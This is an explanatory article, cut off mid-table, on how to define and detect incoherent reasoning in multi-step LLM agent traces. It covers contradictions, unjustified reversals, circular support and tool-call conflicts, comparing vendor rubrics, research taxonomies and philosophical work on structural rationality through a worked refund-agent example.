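# Incoherent reasoning in multi-step LLM agents: contradictions, unjustified reversals, circular support and conflicting tool calls

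## What an agent's trace contains and how incoherence has been defined

An LLM agent is a large language model that pursues a task over several steps and can call tools, which are external functions that do things like search a database, run code or send a payment. Its reasoning is incoherent when those steps fail to fit together. The agent may assert two things that cannot both be true, reverse a conclusion without a reason, support a claim only with the claim itself, or make a tool call that conflicts with what it has just concluded. A reader who checks the steps one at a time can miss the incoherence, because each step may look plausible alone.

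Logicians and philosophers studied contradiction, circularity and rational changes of mind long before language models existed. Lists of agent failures are recent, and their compilers have not settled on one definition of incoherence. They describe the same few faults under different names and with different boundaries. AI researchers also use "incoherence" in a separate, statistical sense.

### Traces, steps and commitments

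*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out the design that much of this work assumes. Earlier research had mostly studied reasoning in text and acting separately. Yao and colleagues had a model do both by enlarging its set of actions from A, the actions that affect an environment, to A ∪ L, where L is the whole of language. An action in A, such as a search, returns an observation. An item of L, which they call a thought, does not affect the environment and returns no observation. It is added to the context, the accumulated text from which the model generates its next output. If the context is cₜ and the model adds the thought âₜ, the next context is cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ). Written reasoning, including any bad conclusion, therefore affects the rest of the run much as a search result does, because it is part of the text that precedes the next step.

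The resulting loop runs from reasoning to tool call to tool result and back. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a series of triples (rᵢ, aᵢ, oᵢ), where rᵢ is a piece of reasoning, aᵢ is a tool call with its arguments and oᵢ is the observation returned. The model generates rᵢ and aᵢ from the user's query and all the earlier triples, while the environment alone produces oᵢ.

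A trace is the written record of such a run: the reasoning, the tool calls, the tool results and the final answer. A step is one unit of the trace. Some researchers record less. For example, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines a trace as the tool calls and the final response, without the reasoning, so its traces can't be used to detect a contradiction between two inferences. Even in a full trace, the reasoning is only what the model wrote. How well it reflects the process that produced the answer is a separate question, called faithfulness.

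For example, a customer asks a shop's refund agent on 20 March 2026 for a refund on order 4417. The shop refunds orders within 30 days of delivery.

1. Reasoning: the shop refunds orders within 30 days of delivery, so the delivery date decides the case.
2. Tool call: look up order 4417.
3. Tool result: delivery on 3 March 2026, price $80.
4. Reasoning: 17 days have passed since delivery, so the order qualifies.
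5. Plan: refund the $80.
6. Tool call: issue a refund of $80 on order 4417.
7. Tool result: refund complete.
8. Final answer: the customer has the $80 back.

All the steps in this trace are consistent with each other. Step 4 follows from the rule, the record and today's date, and step 6 carries out step 5. Changing a single step can make the trace incoherent, even if the new step would be reasonable in another trace.

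A clash in a trace is either between two commitments or between a commitment and an act. A commitment is a claim or plan that the agent has put forward as settled and has not withdrawn. Steps 4 and 5 each contain one. Step 3 does not, because it is the output of the order system, and the date becomes the agent's commitment only when the agent relies on it in step 4. Suppositions don't count either. If the agent had written that the parcel might have arrived in January and that it ought to check, the record of 3 March would not have contradicted it. An agent that writes "I misread the date" and gives a new one has withdrawn the old date, so it has only one commitment about the date. Commitments can be identified from the trace without deciding whether a language model has beliefs.

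### The Reasoning Coherence rubric

The broadest single list of these faults comes from Reasoning Coherence, a metric published by Galileo, which makes tools for evaluating and monitoring agents. A judge model (a language model prompted to grade another model's trace) reads the agent's reasoning and returns 1 for coherent or 0 for incoherent, with an explanation. Splunk publishes almost the same text, but its judge also considers attached content. The two definitions are not independent, because Splunk's parent company, Cisco, has bought Galileo, and Splunk now offers the product as Splunk Agent Observability. The published accuracy figures come from the vendor's own internal dataset.

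The rubric gives six grounds for a score of 0:

1. The chain of reasoning contains an explicit contradiction without a justification.
2. A conclusion or planned action does not follow from the steps before it.
3. The reasoning is circular, or the agent reverses its stance without justification.
4. The reasoning behind the choice of a tool conflicts with the input or with earlier reasoning.
5. The reasoning departs from the latest instructions of the user or the system prompt, which is the operator's standing text.
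6. The agent searches the web for common knowledge, or does so when a specialised tool, such as a weather function, clearly suits the query better.

A score of 1 requires roughly the reverse. Reasoning summaries must support the input and each other, any retraction must be explicit and justified, and explanations, planned actions and tool selections must agree with the input and reinforce one another. Web searches need a reason and suitable search terms. (To "support the LLM's input" is an odd phrase, since reasoning responds to an input; presumably the vendor means that the two should agree.)

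The two lists are not exact opposites, because mutual support requires more than the absence of conflict. Suppose the refund agent remarked between steps 4 and 5 that the customer had been with the shop for six years. The remark neither supports nor conflicts with anything else in the trace. If a judge reads the positive condition strictly, the remark fails it, even though none of the six grounds for a 0 applies.

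Grounds 1, 3 and 4 are about coherence. Ground 2 is too, but more loosely, because it covers every bad inference, including a step that lacks support but contradicts nothing. Ground 5 concerns obedience. If the system prompt required a manager's approval for any refund above $50 and the agent never mentioned the requirement, the eight steps above would fit together as well as before. The agent would have broken a rule, but it would be incoherent only if it had first accepted the rule, by writing at step 1 that an $80 refund needs approval, and had then gone ahead without it. Ground 6 concerns good judgement about tools. Searching the web for a fact that every adult knows wastes time and money, but it need not conflict with anything else in the trace. The vendor has the judge treat a search as justified when it can't tell whether the query concerns common knowledge.

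The rubric also covers less than its name suggests, because each score applies to a single call to the model. This is a serious gap for an agent that works by repeating the loop many times. The refund trace takes three calls. The first generates steps 1 and 2, the second generates steps 4 to 6 after the order record comes back, and the third generates step 8. If step 8 told the customer that the shop had declined the refund, it would conflict with step 6, which came from a different call. The judge's listed inputs are the latest user input, the system prompt, and the reasoning, tool calls and output of the call being scored. The judge could catch the conflict only if the input recorded for the third call included the earlier steps.

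Nor do Galileo and Splunk offer any test of when a retraction is justified, although the first and third grounds both turn on it.

### Three research taxonomies

Researchers have mostly studied these faults by sorting failed or interrupted runs into types. In *SHIELDA*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 55 studies and identified 36 kinds of exception, grouped by the part of the agent each affects, such as its goal, memory or tools. Two of the 36 concern reasoning. One of these, "contradictory reasoning", is internally inconsistent logic, such as asserting a claim and its negation across steps or turns. Zhou and colleagues draw here on an earlier classification of errors in AI-generated text, which adds the condition that the model contradicts its earlier statements without having received new information. This condition excludes changes that new information justifies. If a corrected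 record moved the delivery to 3 January, for example, an agent that first found the order eligible and then ineligible would have contradicted its earlier statement, but with good reason. The condition does not distinguish an agent that holds two incompatible claims at once from one that gives up the first for the second, although the trace contains a standing contradiction only in the first case.

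The second entry, "circular or invalid reasoning", is looser. It covers both reasoning that returns to prior assumptions without new evidence and any logically flawed step. Zhou and colleagues include agents that keep querying the same information, a pattern Yao and colleagues had seen in 2022. They labelled failed runs by hand and attributed 47% to reasoning errors, a category that included failure to escape from repeated thoughts and actions. But an agent can repeat itself without using circular support. If it looks up order 4417 four times, it is stuck, but the record still supports the delivery date it reads on the fourth try.

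The tool entries in *SHIELDA* cover failed invocations, faulty outputs and unavailable tools. None of the taxonomy's 36 entries covers a well-formed call that executes successfully but contradicts the reasoning the agent has just given.

Gao and colleagues use the term "reasoning discontinuity" in their instructions to a judge model, DeepSeek-V3.1, which sorted failed runs on a benchmark of multi-step questions into three types. Under-calling means that the agent never makes a tool call it needed. Tool execution failure means that a call yields nothing usable and the agent does not recover. Reasoning discontinuity has a vague definition, a "flawed or incoherent" connection between steps, but its indicators are more specific: the agent breaks off a line of reasoning, forgets a constraint, mixes up variables or makes an invalid deduction. Gao and colleagues rename this category "reasoning error"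 when they report results. The change is fair, since a single deduction can be invalid without conflicting with another step.

A count of discontinuities would miss some runs in which the agent contradicts itself, for two reasons. First, the judge assigns each run one primary type and considers the other two types before discontinuity, so it labels an agent that contradicted itself and also skipped a necessary call as under-calling. Second, the judge sees only failed runs, along with the correct answer, so a trace that contradicts itself but reaches the right answer is never counted. Gao and colleagues do recognise one conflict between words and actions, in which an agent writes that it is using a tool and then makes no call, but they classify it as under-calling.

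*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides agent failures into ten modes and gives that sort of clash its own mode, "action mismatch". It occurs when an action contradicts, or fails to align with, the intent of the reasoning step immediately before it. A judge model receives the purpose of that step, the name of the tool and its arguments, and checks whether the type of action matches the intent, whether the tool suits the task, and whether the action advances the task.

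This is the most precise of the three definitions and also the narrowest. Suppose step 4 had found that 37 days had passed since delivery and the window had closed, but step 5 had planned a refund anyway. Step 6 would match step 5, so the test would find no mismatch, even though the agent would be issuing a refund that contradicts its own finding in step 4. The third question, by contrast, can fault an agent that follows its plan. If an agent plans to look up the order a second time and does so, a judge may still fault the call because it doesn't advance the task. Bi and colleagues have a separate mode for loops of repeated steps, but none for two pieces of reasoning that contradict each other.

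| Definition | Contradictory reasoning steps | Circular support | Unjustified reversal | Tool call against earlier reasoning | Stretch of trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo and Splunk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | One model call |
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Yes, merged with invalid inference | Only as a contradiction without new information | No | Steps or turns |
| Gao and colleagues | Not by name | Only as looping | No | Only a call announced and never made | A whole failed run |
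| Bi and colleagues | No | No, repeated steps only | No | Yes | An action and the reasoning step just before it |

The vendor's list covers the widest range of faults but applies to only a short stretch of the trace. A definition for agents needs to apply that list to the whole run, leaving out its clauses on obedience and web searches.

### Variation between runs, and bad prose

A different literature uses neighbouring words for something that no single trace can show. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure what they call error-incoherence. They generally put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

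error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error, and variance is the part that varies from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 when the model errs identically every time and 1 when its errors have no consistent direction. Across the tasks and frontier models that Hägele and colleagues tested, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions. However, they measured outcomes, such as chosen answers and passed unit tests. For open-ended safety questions, they compared the answers but not the reasoning.

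An agent can therefore be incoherent in either sense without being incoherent in the other. A refund agent that found the order eligible at step 4, treated it as ineligible at step 5 and wrongly refused the refund in all 30 runs would have an error-incoherence of 0. Another agent might grant the refund in half its runs and refuse it in the rest, yet have eight steps that were consistent with each other in every run. This could happen if, in the runs it got wrong, it misread the delivery date at the start and reasoned soundly from there.

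Yagubyan measured how much an agent's tool calls vary between runs of the same task. He ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, which gave 1,140 traces. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference had to come from the model. To compare two runs, he counted the edits needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer list, and subtracted the result from 1. This similarity averaged 0.87 over pairs of runs. For arguments, he took the share of name-and-value pairs that two calls at the same position had in common, which averaged 0.69. Agents got 90.2% of runs right where tool-sequence similarity was at least 0.90 and 61.2% where it was lower, but argument similarity did not predict success.

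Consistency across runs matters to someone running a refund desk, since two customers with identical orders should get identical treatment. But measuring it takes at least two runs, whereas incoherence in the sense used here can occur within one. An agent that makes the same conflicting call every time could even score high on consistency.

Clumsy writing doesn't make a trace incoherent either. For example, "17 d since deliv, under 30, refund ok" is sound reasoning. Fluent writing can contain a contradiction and make it harder to spot. Missing reasoning doesn't prove that there is a contradiction, and Galileo sensibly tells judges not to penalise an empty or missing reasoning summary.

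### Four forms

The refund trace can contain all four forms of incoherence covered here: contradictions, unjustified reversals, circular support and tool-call conflicts. A contradiction consists of two or more commitments that the agent holds at the same time and that cannot all be true. For example, the agent places the order within the 30 days at step 4, treats the period as over at step 5, and withdraws neither claim. Support is circular when it leads back to the claim itself and to no independent evidence, as when the agent calls the order eligible because a refund is due, and the refund due because the order is eligible. A tool-call conflict is a call, or an argument in it, that is inconsistent with commitments the agent still holds, such as a refund of $800 at step 6 after a plan to refund $80.

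The last form is the unjustified reversal, in which the agent abandons a commitment for its opposite without adequate reason. The agent finds the order eligible at step 4 and then says it is ineligible, although the rule, the delivery date and the calendar have not changed. If it openly withdraws the first verdict, no contradiction remains in the trace, because only one verdict still stands. To detect the fault, a judge has to check what reason the agent had for changing its verdict.

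## How incoherence differs from an error of fact

An error of fact is a mismatch between a step and the world, while incoherence is a mismatch between steps. A trace can have either fault without the other, so a judge has to check for both. But the two faults are not fully independent, because claims that contradict each other cannot all be true.

### Four versions of the refund trace

Order 4417 arrived on 3 March 2026, 17 days before the customer asked for a refund. In each version below, the agent starts by correctly stating that the shop refunds orders within 30 days of delivery.

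| Delivery date as read | Days counted | Verdict | Action | Date correct? | Steps coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 17 | Eligible | Refunds | Yes | Yes |
| 3 February | 45 | Not eligible | Refuses | No | Yes |
| 3 March | 17 | Not eligible | Refunds | Yes | No |
| 3 February | 45 | Eligible | Refuses | No | No |

The agent that misreads the date, counts 45 days and refuses reasons coherently, although its answer is wrong. It counts correctly from the date it read, applies the rule correctly and does what the rule requires. With the right date, the same reasoning would produce the right answer.

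The agent that counts 17 days, finds the order ineligible and pays the refund anyway has the opposite problem. Its verdict contradicts the rule and the count, and its refund contradicts its verdict. The two contradictions cancel out, so the customer gets the refund they are owed. A shop that checked only whether refunds were correct would miss the contradictions, and on the next order the agent might act on a wrong verdict.

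The agent in the last row has both faults. Correcting the date would not be enough, because the agent refuses a refund immediately after finding the order eligible.

The verdict "not eligible" after 17 days is both false and inconsistent with the rule and the count. A trace that contradicts itself must contain at least one false claim, and here the rule, the count and the verdict can't all be true. The other forms of incoherence don't require a falsehood. Two claims that support only each other can both be true, and an agent can make a tool call that conflicts with its plan even when every claim leading to the plan is true.

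### Structural and substantive rationality

Philosophers draw a similar line between structural and substantive rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), people are structurally irrational when their mental states fail to cohere, as when someone believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. Substantive rationality means responding properly to reasons, including evidence. Someone who bets their life savings on a horse race is substantively irrational, even if all their beliefs and plans fit together.

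A charge of structural irrationality usually concerns a combination of attitudes, and one can make it without knowing which of them is at fault or anything about the person's situation. Likewise, a reader who doesn't know when the parcel arrived can still see that the refund agent's "17 days", "within 30 days" and "not eligible" are inconsistent. But the reader needs the order record to fault the agent that read 3 February.

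An agent can be substantively rational and still be wrong. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which Lois is about to eat fish that, unknown to her, contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, but she isn't irrational for failing to respond to that reason, because she is unaware of it. Similarly, if the courier had logged the wrong delivery date, an agent that relied on the record would believe something false without having reasoned badly. An error of fact can therefore come from ignoring good evidence or from trusting bad evidence, and only the first is a fault in the agent's reasoning.

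An agent that misreads the order record fails to respond to evidence. The encyclopedia describes a narrow sense of incoherence in which only states that respond to judgement, such as beliefs and intentions, can be incoherent with each other. In this sense, a belief that clashes with what someone sees is unreasonable but not incoherent. A tool result plays much the same part in an agent's trace as a perception does in a person.

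Philosophers disagree about whether both kinds should be called "rationality", though the choice of word matters little for grading a trace. In *Rationality through Reasoning* (2013), Broome reserves the word for coherence. One argument for this is that whether someone is rational depends only on their mind, whereas their reasons can depend on facts they don't know, like the salmonella. In *Fitting Things Together* (2021), Alex Worsnip treats both as genuine kinds of rationality and reduces neither to the other. In a review of the book, Way (2022) praises the case for keeping them apart but asks what makes them two kinds of the same thing.

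The exact form of a requirement of coherence matters more. Take the requirement to intend what one believes one ought to do. Writing B for "believes", O for "ought", I for "intends" and R for "rationality requires", philosophers have stated it in two ways:

narrow scope: B(OΦ) → R(IΦ)

wide scope: R(B(OΦ) → IΦ)

If the agent wrongly concludes that it ought to refuse the refund, then on the narrow reading rationality requires it to plan a refusal, so its mistake creates a requirement to act badly. On the wide reading, rationality forbids only holding that conclusion while not planning to refuse, so the agent can comply by planning to refuse or by dropping the conclusion. Broome defends the wide reading, and Way describes Worsnip's requirements as "wide-scope in spirit".

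Defenders of the narrow reading object that the two ways of complying are not equally good. If an agent finds that it owes a customer $80, notices that it has no plan to pay, and drops the finding for that reason, it has become coherent in an improper way. Wide-scope theorists can agree and explain the fault with separate rules about which states may be based on which. That approach seems better for evaluating traces. A judge can label the steps incoherent because they clash, but needs other grounds to decide which of them should be revised.

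### Why coherence should matter at all

An agent's claims will be consistent if they are all true. When some are false, making them consistent may just spread the error, as when an agent misreads the date and then reasons correctly from the wrong date. So it is fair to ask whether coherence has any value in itself. Niko Kolodny raised this problem in *Why Be Rational?* (2005), where he asked what reason anyone has to comply with requirements of coherence as such.

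Part of Kolodny's challenge concerns deliberation. Someone deciding whether to believe a claim looks at the evidence for it and doesn't normally ask whether believing it would make them more coherent. Fit with one's other beliefs seems to be the wrong kind of reason to hold a belief. Daoust (2020) reports that Kolodny finds no reason to be consistent, while Broome is convinced that requirements of consistency carry authority but can't find a satisfactory argument for this. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Structural Rationality*, Kolodny's later scepticism covers only "formal coherence as such", which includes consistency of belief and taking the means to one's ends. He still accepts requirements against akrasia, which is holding an attitude, or failing to hold one, against one's own judgement of what one ought to do or believe.

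Some philosophers have replied that coherence serves something else worth having, such as governing oneself or being intelligible to others. Critics answer that a person can sometimes have these goods without coherence, or that not everyone has a reason to want them. Other philosophers hold that the reason to be coherent needs no further support. Kolodny finds this view fetishistic because it treats a tidy mind as worth pursuing for its own sake.

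A more promising reply is that incoherence guarantees that something has gone wrong. Evidence can't adequately support both a claim and its negation, so anyone who believes both has at least one belief they shouldn't. This explains why incoherence is a fault without treating coherence as valuable in itself.

The reply faces counterexamples as a general theory of incoherence. Suppose the shop permits goodwill refunds but doesn't require them. The agent decides to give one and knows that it must call the refund tool to do so, but it doesn't plan to call the tool. The decision is permissible, the belief is correct, and not calling the tool is also permissible because the shop owes nobody the money. Each part is acceptable on its own, but the combination is incoherent. Degrees of confidence may raise the same problem. If the evidence permits a confidence of either 0.60 or 0.61 in a claim, it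 also permits 0.40 or 0.39 in its negation, but holding 0.61 and 0.40 together would be incoherent because they add up to more than 1.

Worsnip also denies that the guarantee always holds. He proposes instead that coherence gives people reasons to structure their deliberation in a certain way. For example, someone wondering who will win the World Cup rules out from the start believing both that Brazil will win and that France will, rather than considering each belief separately. Way suspects there is a simpler explanation, namely that Brazil and France can't both win. He would rather say that the incoherence of two beliefs is itself a reason against holding both.

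An auditor of AI agents can use incoherence without settling this dispute. The counterexamples involve plans and degrees of confidence, but when two flat claims contradict each other, at least one must be false. Even someone who sees no value in consistency has reason to look for the false one. The contradiction doesn't show which one it is. An agent that has written "17 days", "30-day limit" and "not eligible" could restore consistency by correcting the verdict or by changing the count to 37. Only the order record shows that the count was right.

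### An early detector built on contradiction

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, used contradictions to find false statements without looking anything up. They had four models write a total of 360 encyclopedia-style descriptions of 30 subjects. For each sentence, a small program extracted a relation, such as "he; was born; 1955", and deleted the last part. The same model then received the preceding text and the incomplete relation, and wrote a new sentence to complete it. If the new sentence contradicted the original, at least one of them had to be false.

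By this method, 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences were self-contradictory. Rates ranged from 15.7% for GPT-4 to 22.9% for Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Annotators could not check 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions against Wikipedia or other online text, so a search-based fact-checker would probably have missed them.

The 17.7% is closer to a measure of variation between runs than to a count of contradictions within a trace, because each contradicting sentence came from a fresh query and never appeared in the original text. Mündler and colleagues left contradictions between different positions in a text to future work. The models they tested are also now several generations old.

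Their results also show that finding a contradiction does little to identify the correct fact. In one case, ChatGPT gave a computer scientist's date of birth as 15 August 1955 and then, on the second query, his year of birth as 1960. He was born in 1957. Both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, so choosing one of the two would usually have left an error in place. Mündler and colleagues instead had a model delete the disputed detail, which left the true but less specific statement that the man was born in the United States. Deletion works for a biography, but a refund agent that deleted its disputed delivery date would have nothing left to decide the case with.

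The researchers acknowledge that the method can't detect a false claim that the model repeats every time. For example, an agent that consistently misreads 3 March as 3 February would pass.

### Labelling facts and logic separately

To measure the two kinds of fault separately, annotators must grade a step's logic without being influenced by whether its facts are true. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) splits this work into two tasks. Its dataset, REVEAL, has 1,002 step-by-step answers from three language models to 704 questions, with 3,360 steps in total. Annotators first marked whether each step brought in outside knowledge, drew an inference from earlier steps, or did both. In one task, they judged the inferences while assuming that all the outside facts were true. In the other, they compared each factual step with up to three Wikipedia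 passages and ignored the logic.

One of their examples is a question about whether Texas or California has more people. The answer gives populations of 39.53 million for Texas and 39.24 million for California, and concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference is marked "correct" because it would follow if the figures were right. The refund agent that counts 45 days from 3 February would likewise be marked wrong on the fact and correct on the inference.

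The models had far more trouble with facts than with logic. In 77.3% of the answers, at least one step lacked full support from the passages, whereas 18.5% had a logically incorrect step. The first figure overstates the number of factual errors, because a claim can be true even if the passages don't support it. When Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 unsupported steps by hand, only 19 were false.

Automatic graders, by contrast, were worse at judging logic than at judging whether a passage supported a step. On a 100-point score that balances missed cases against false alarms, the best scores were 88.4 for support and 77.6 for logic. Graders that prompted a language model tended to accept bad inferences. All the graders date from 2023 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about current judge models.

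A step can be marked "correct" for logic without the reasoning being fully coherent. For example, a step that merely repeats an earlier claim follows from it, so circular support can pass. Jacovi and colleagues also leave the logic label undefined for a step that comes after a faulty inference, so one early mistake in a long trace can leave many later steps ungraded.

### Errors that a step inherits

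Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, tackle the problem of later steps by recording what each step depends on. The premises of a step are the smallest set of earlier steps from which someone could verify it. If sᵢ is the step, Pᵢ its premises and F a function that returns 1 when the step is verifiable and 0 when it isn't, then

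F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1, and F(sᵢ | Pᵢ without sⱼ) = 0 for every sⱼ in Pᵢ.

A step's premises are together enough to support it, and removing any one makes the rest insufficient. A model identifies the premises of each step, then checks the step in isolation for mathematical errors and against its premises alone for logical errors. A step that fails either check has a "native" error. A step that passes both but rests on a faulty premise has an "accumulation" error, meaning that the error comes from an earlier step.

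In the coherent but wrong refund trace, "delivered on 3 February" is the original error. The count of 45 days, the verdict and the refusal are wrong because they depend on that date. A judge that counted bad steps would find four, although only one needs fixing and no two of them conflict.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on answers to mathematical word problems. On wrong answers to school-level problems, GPT-4o identified 48.2% of native errors and only 13.2% of inherited ones when it saw the whole solution so far. When it picked out the premises first and checked each step against them, it identified 55.1% and 44.9%. Llama 3.1 70B improved even more on inherited errors, from 12% to 57.5%, but its accuracy on correct steps fell from 96.8% to 88.8% because it wrongly faulted more of them. Another model, o1-preview, supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked 71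 samples by hand and disagreed with five of the error labels and four of the premise labels.

Checking a step only against its premises removes distractions, but it also misses contradictions with earlier claims that the step doesn't depend on. Suppose the agent writes early on that the customer has already had a refund for order 4417, and later works out from the date and the rule that it should pay one. The later step follows from its premises but conflicts with the earlier claim, which the check leaves out.

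### Arithmetic slips, forgotten results and unstated premises

Some faults are hard to classify as incoherence or an error of fact. One way to tell is to ignore the tool results and look only at the agent's own commitments. If the fault is still visible, the commitments don't fit together; otherwise, the agent mishandled its evidence. The agent that misread the date is coherent by this test, since nothing it wrote after the record came back conflicts with 3 February.

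An arithmetic slip usually fails the check. Suppose the agent writes that delivery was on 3 March, that today is 20 March, and that 37 days have passed. These can't all be true, whatever the order record shows, so by a strict definition the agent has contradicted itself, though in ordinary speech we would say it miscounted. Annotators also find such cases difficult. Jacovi and colleagues set aside answers on which their annotators could not agree, and calculations or units were a factor in 42% of the disputed logic steps. Mukherjee and colleagues began with separate labels for mathematical errors and logical inconsistencies, but merged them because models kept confusing the two.

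Philosophers face a version of this problem with inconsistencies that only a complex proof would expose. Some hold that a person is structurally irrational only if they recognise the inconsistency. That condition is of little use for a trace, because a judge cannot see what the agent recognised. A more practical policy is to count an arithmetic slip as a contradiction but label it a miscalculation, because a calculator would fix it and everything after it may be coherent. An agent that writes "17 days" at one step and "37 days" at the next, with no correction, has a more serious problem because it has no settled count.

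Forgetting a tool result may lead to an error of fact or to incoherence, depending on whether the agent has already stated the result. If the agent looks up the order, ignores the record and takes 3 February from the customer's message, it has neglected its best evidence but contradicted nothing it said. If it first writes "delivered on 3 March, so 17 days" and six steps later refuses because the parcel came in February, it has contradicted its own earlier statement. In an intermediate case, the agent may write that the delivery date decides the matter, look the date up, and then approve the refund because the customer has been loyal for six years. It never states a wrong date, but it departs from its own account of what the decision depends on, which is incoherent unless it explains the change.

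When a reasoning step leaves out a premise, a judge should supply it and check whether it fits the rest of the trace. For example, "17 days have passed, so the order qualifies" strictly follows only if there is a time limit of at least 17 days. A judge that required every premise to be stated would fail most good reasoning, by people as well as by models. Coherence also doesn't require anyone to write out everything that follows from their beliefs. As the philosopher Gilbert Harman pointed out, that would clutter the mind with trivia.

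The same approach works for a bad verdict. If the agent writes only "17 days have passed, so the order doesn't qualify", a reader can supply a 14-day limit. The reasoning is then coherent, but the agent has made an error of fact about the shop's policy. If the agent has already written that the limit is 30 days, supplying a 14-day limit would contradict it, so the same sentence is incoherent.

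## Contradictions between steps

A trace contains a contradiction at step t when the agent's standing commitments, taken together with some stated background assumptions, entail something that cannot be true. Let Cₜ be the set of commitments that the agent has made by step t and has not withdrawn, and let B be the background assumptions. The condition is then

Cₜ ∪ B ⊢ ⊥

where ∪ pools the two sets, ⊢ means "logically entails", and ⊥ is any statement that is false in every possible situation, such as "the order is eligible and the order is not eligible". A claim that merely happens to be wrong, such as a misread delivery date, does not meet the condition.

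In classical logic, a contradiction entails every statement, which logicians call the principle of explosion. Language models, like people, don't derive everything from a contradiction. But a refund agent that keeps both "eligible" and "not eligible" in its reasoning has a premise for paying and a premise for refusing, so its written reasoning no longer favours either decision.

### Suppositions, times, scope and background

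Each part of the definition prevents a judge from reporting contradictions that aren't there. Suppositions are not commitments, so an agent can assume a claim to refute it: "Suppose the parcel came in January. Then the customer couldn't have reported it missing in February, but she did, so it came later." A judge that counted the supposition as a commitment would report a contradiction in a sound argument.

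The step index matters because the world changes during a run, often because the agent changes it. If the agent notes at step 3 that refund_4417.txt exists, deletes it at step 5, and notes at step 6 that it does not exist, both notes are correct. A judge comparing them has to record the time each claim is about. The agent would contradict its step 3 note if it wrote at step 6 that the file had never existed.

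Two claims can also differ in scope. "Refunds arrive at once" and "refunds take five working days" are compatible if the agent means store credit in the first and card payments in the second. General rules are harder to judge because people often state them without their exceptions. An agent that writes "the shop refunds orders within 30 days" and later "the shop doesn't refund gift cards" has probably added an exception. If it had first written "the shop refunds all orders within 30 days, without exception", the two claims would conflict.

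Background assumptions are necessary because few contradictions are visible in the words alone. "Delivered on 3 March" and "delivered 45 days ago" conflict if today is 20 March, but not if it is 17 April. The judge should state these assumptions, since a doubtful one can create a contradiction. For example, "the customer has already had a refund" and "the shop owes the customer $80" seem incompatible if the judge assumes that refunds are always for the full price. The assumptions must also be consistent with each other, or every trace will count as contradictory, even an empty one.

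### Commitment stores

The definition depends on knowing which sentences are commitments, and reasoning models write a lot of sentences that aren't. Charles Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970) tracks commitments in a dialogue by giving each speaker a commitment store, a public record of the statements the speaker currently stands by. Asserting a statement adds it to the store. *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) describes two further moves in one of Hamblin's systems. A speaker withdraws a statement S by saying "No commitment S". If a speaker's store contains both S and its negation, the other speaker can say "Resolve S", and the first speaker must then withdraw one of them.

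A store records what someone has said, so it can contain a contradiction that no one has noticed. An agent working alone has no partner to say "Resolve S", so a contradiction can remain in its store until the run ends.

Here is how a store would change during some exploratory reasoning about order 4417:

| The agent writes | Change to its store |
|---|---|
| "Perhaps the parcel arrived in January." | None |
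| "If it arrived in January, the order is too old." | Adds the conditional, but neither half of it |
| "The record gives 3 March, so 17 days have passed." | Adds the date and the count |
| "The order qualifies." | Adds the verdict |
| "That record was for order 4471, so ignore the date." | Removes the date |
| "Order 4417 arrived on 3 January, 76 days ago, and doesn't qualify." | Adds a new date, count and verdict |

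On a literal reading, this agent contradicts itself. It withdrew the date of 3 March but not the claims "17 days" and "the order qualifies", so the store still contains both alongside their opposites. Calling this a contradiction seems unfair, because anyone reading the trace would understand that the correction also covered those claims.

For Krabbe, retracting one claim also retracts others, though in a different direction. In his example, Peter says the fine skating weather will hold, because John says the almanac says so. When Peter gives up on the almanac, he also loses his commitments to John's report and John's reliability, which were useful only in combination with the almanac. He keeps his claim about the weather and offers a new reason for it. The rule suits a debate because it stops an opponent from attacking premises that no longer matter.

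In an agent's trace, it makes more sense for a retraction to extend to the conclusions drawn from the retracted claim. An agent that withdraws a date should be treated as also withdrawing anything it reached only by using that date, which in this case is the count and the first verdict. It should keep the 30-day rule, even though it used the rule together with the date, because reading the wrong record is no reason to doubt the shop's policy.

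A judge shouldn't treat every new claim as a silent withdrawal of the old one, because then no later step could contradict an earlier one. If the agent had never mentioned the mix-up over order numbers, both verdicts would stand and the trace would contain a contradiction. The agent must signal the withdrawal, though "wait, wrong order" is enough. Whether it had a good reason to withdraw the claim is a separate question.

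Krabbe distinguishes assertions, which a speaker must defend if challenged, from concessions, which a speaker only allows the other side to use. An agent makes a concession when it writes "let's take the customer's word that the box was damaged". The concession becomes a commitment if the agent decides the case on that basis, but not if it goes on to show that the customer would get no refund even if the box was damaged. Krabbe also recognises "dark-side" commitments, which others can only infer from a speaker's background or behaviour. It is best to leave these out when judging a trace for contradictions, since a judge would have to guess at them.

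### Pairs and larger sets

A contradiction is explicit when the agent asserts both a statement and its negation, such as "eligible" and "not eligible". It is implied when the reader has to make an inference to find it. For example, the reader has to count the days to see that "delivered on 3 March" contradicts "45 days have passed".

Some implied contradictions don't involve any conflicting pair. Suppose order 4417 was for a lamp and a shade, and the agent writes these three sentences at widely separated steps:

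1. At least one of the two items arrived broken. (The customer's complaint convinced it.)
2. The lamp arrived intact. (It looked at a photograph.)
3. The shade arrived intact. (It read the courier's report.)

There are four possible situations:

| Lamp | Shade | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | False | True | True |
| Intact | Broken | True | True | False |
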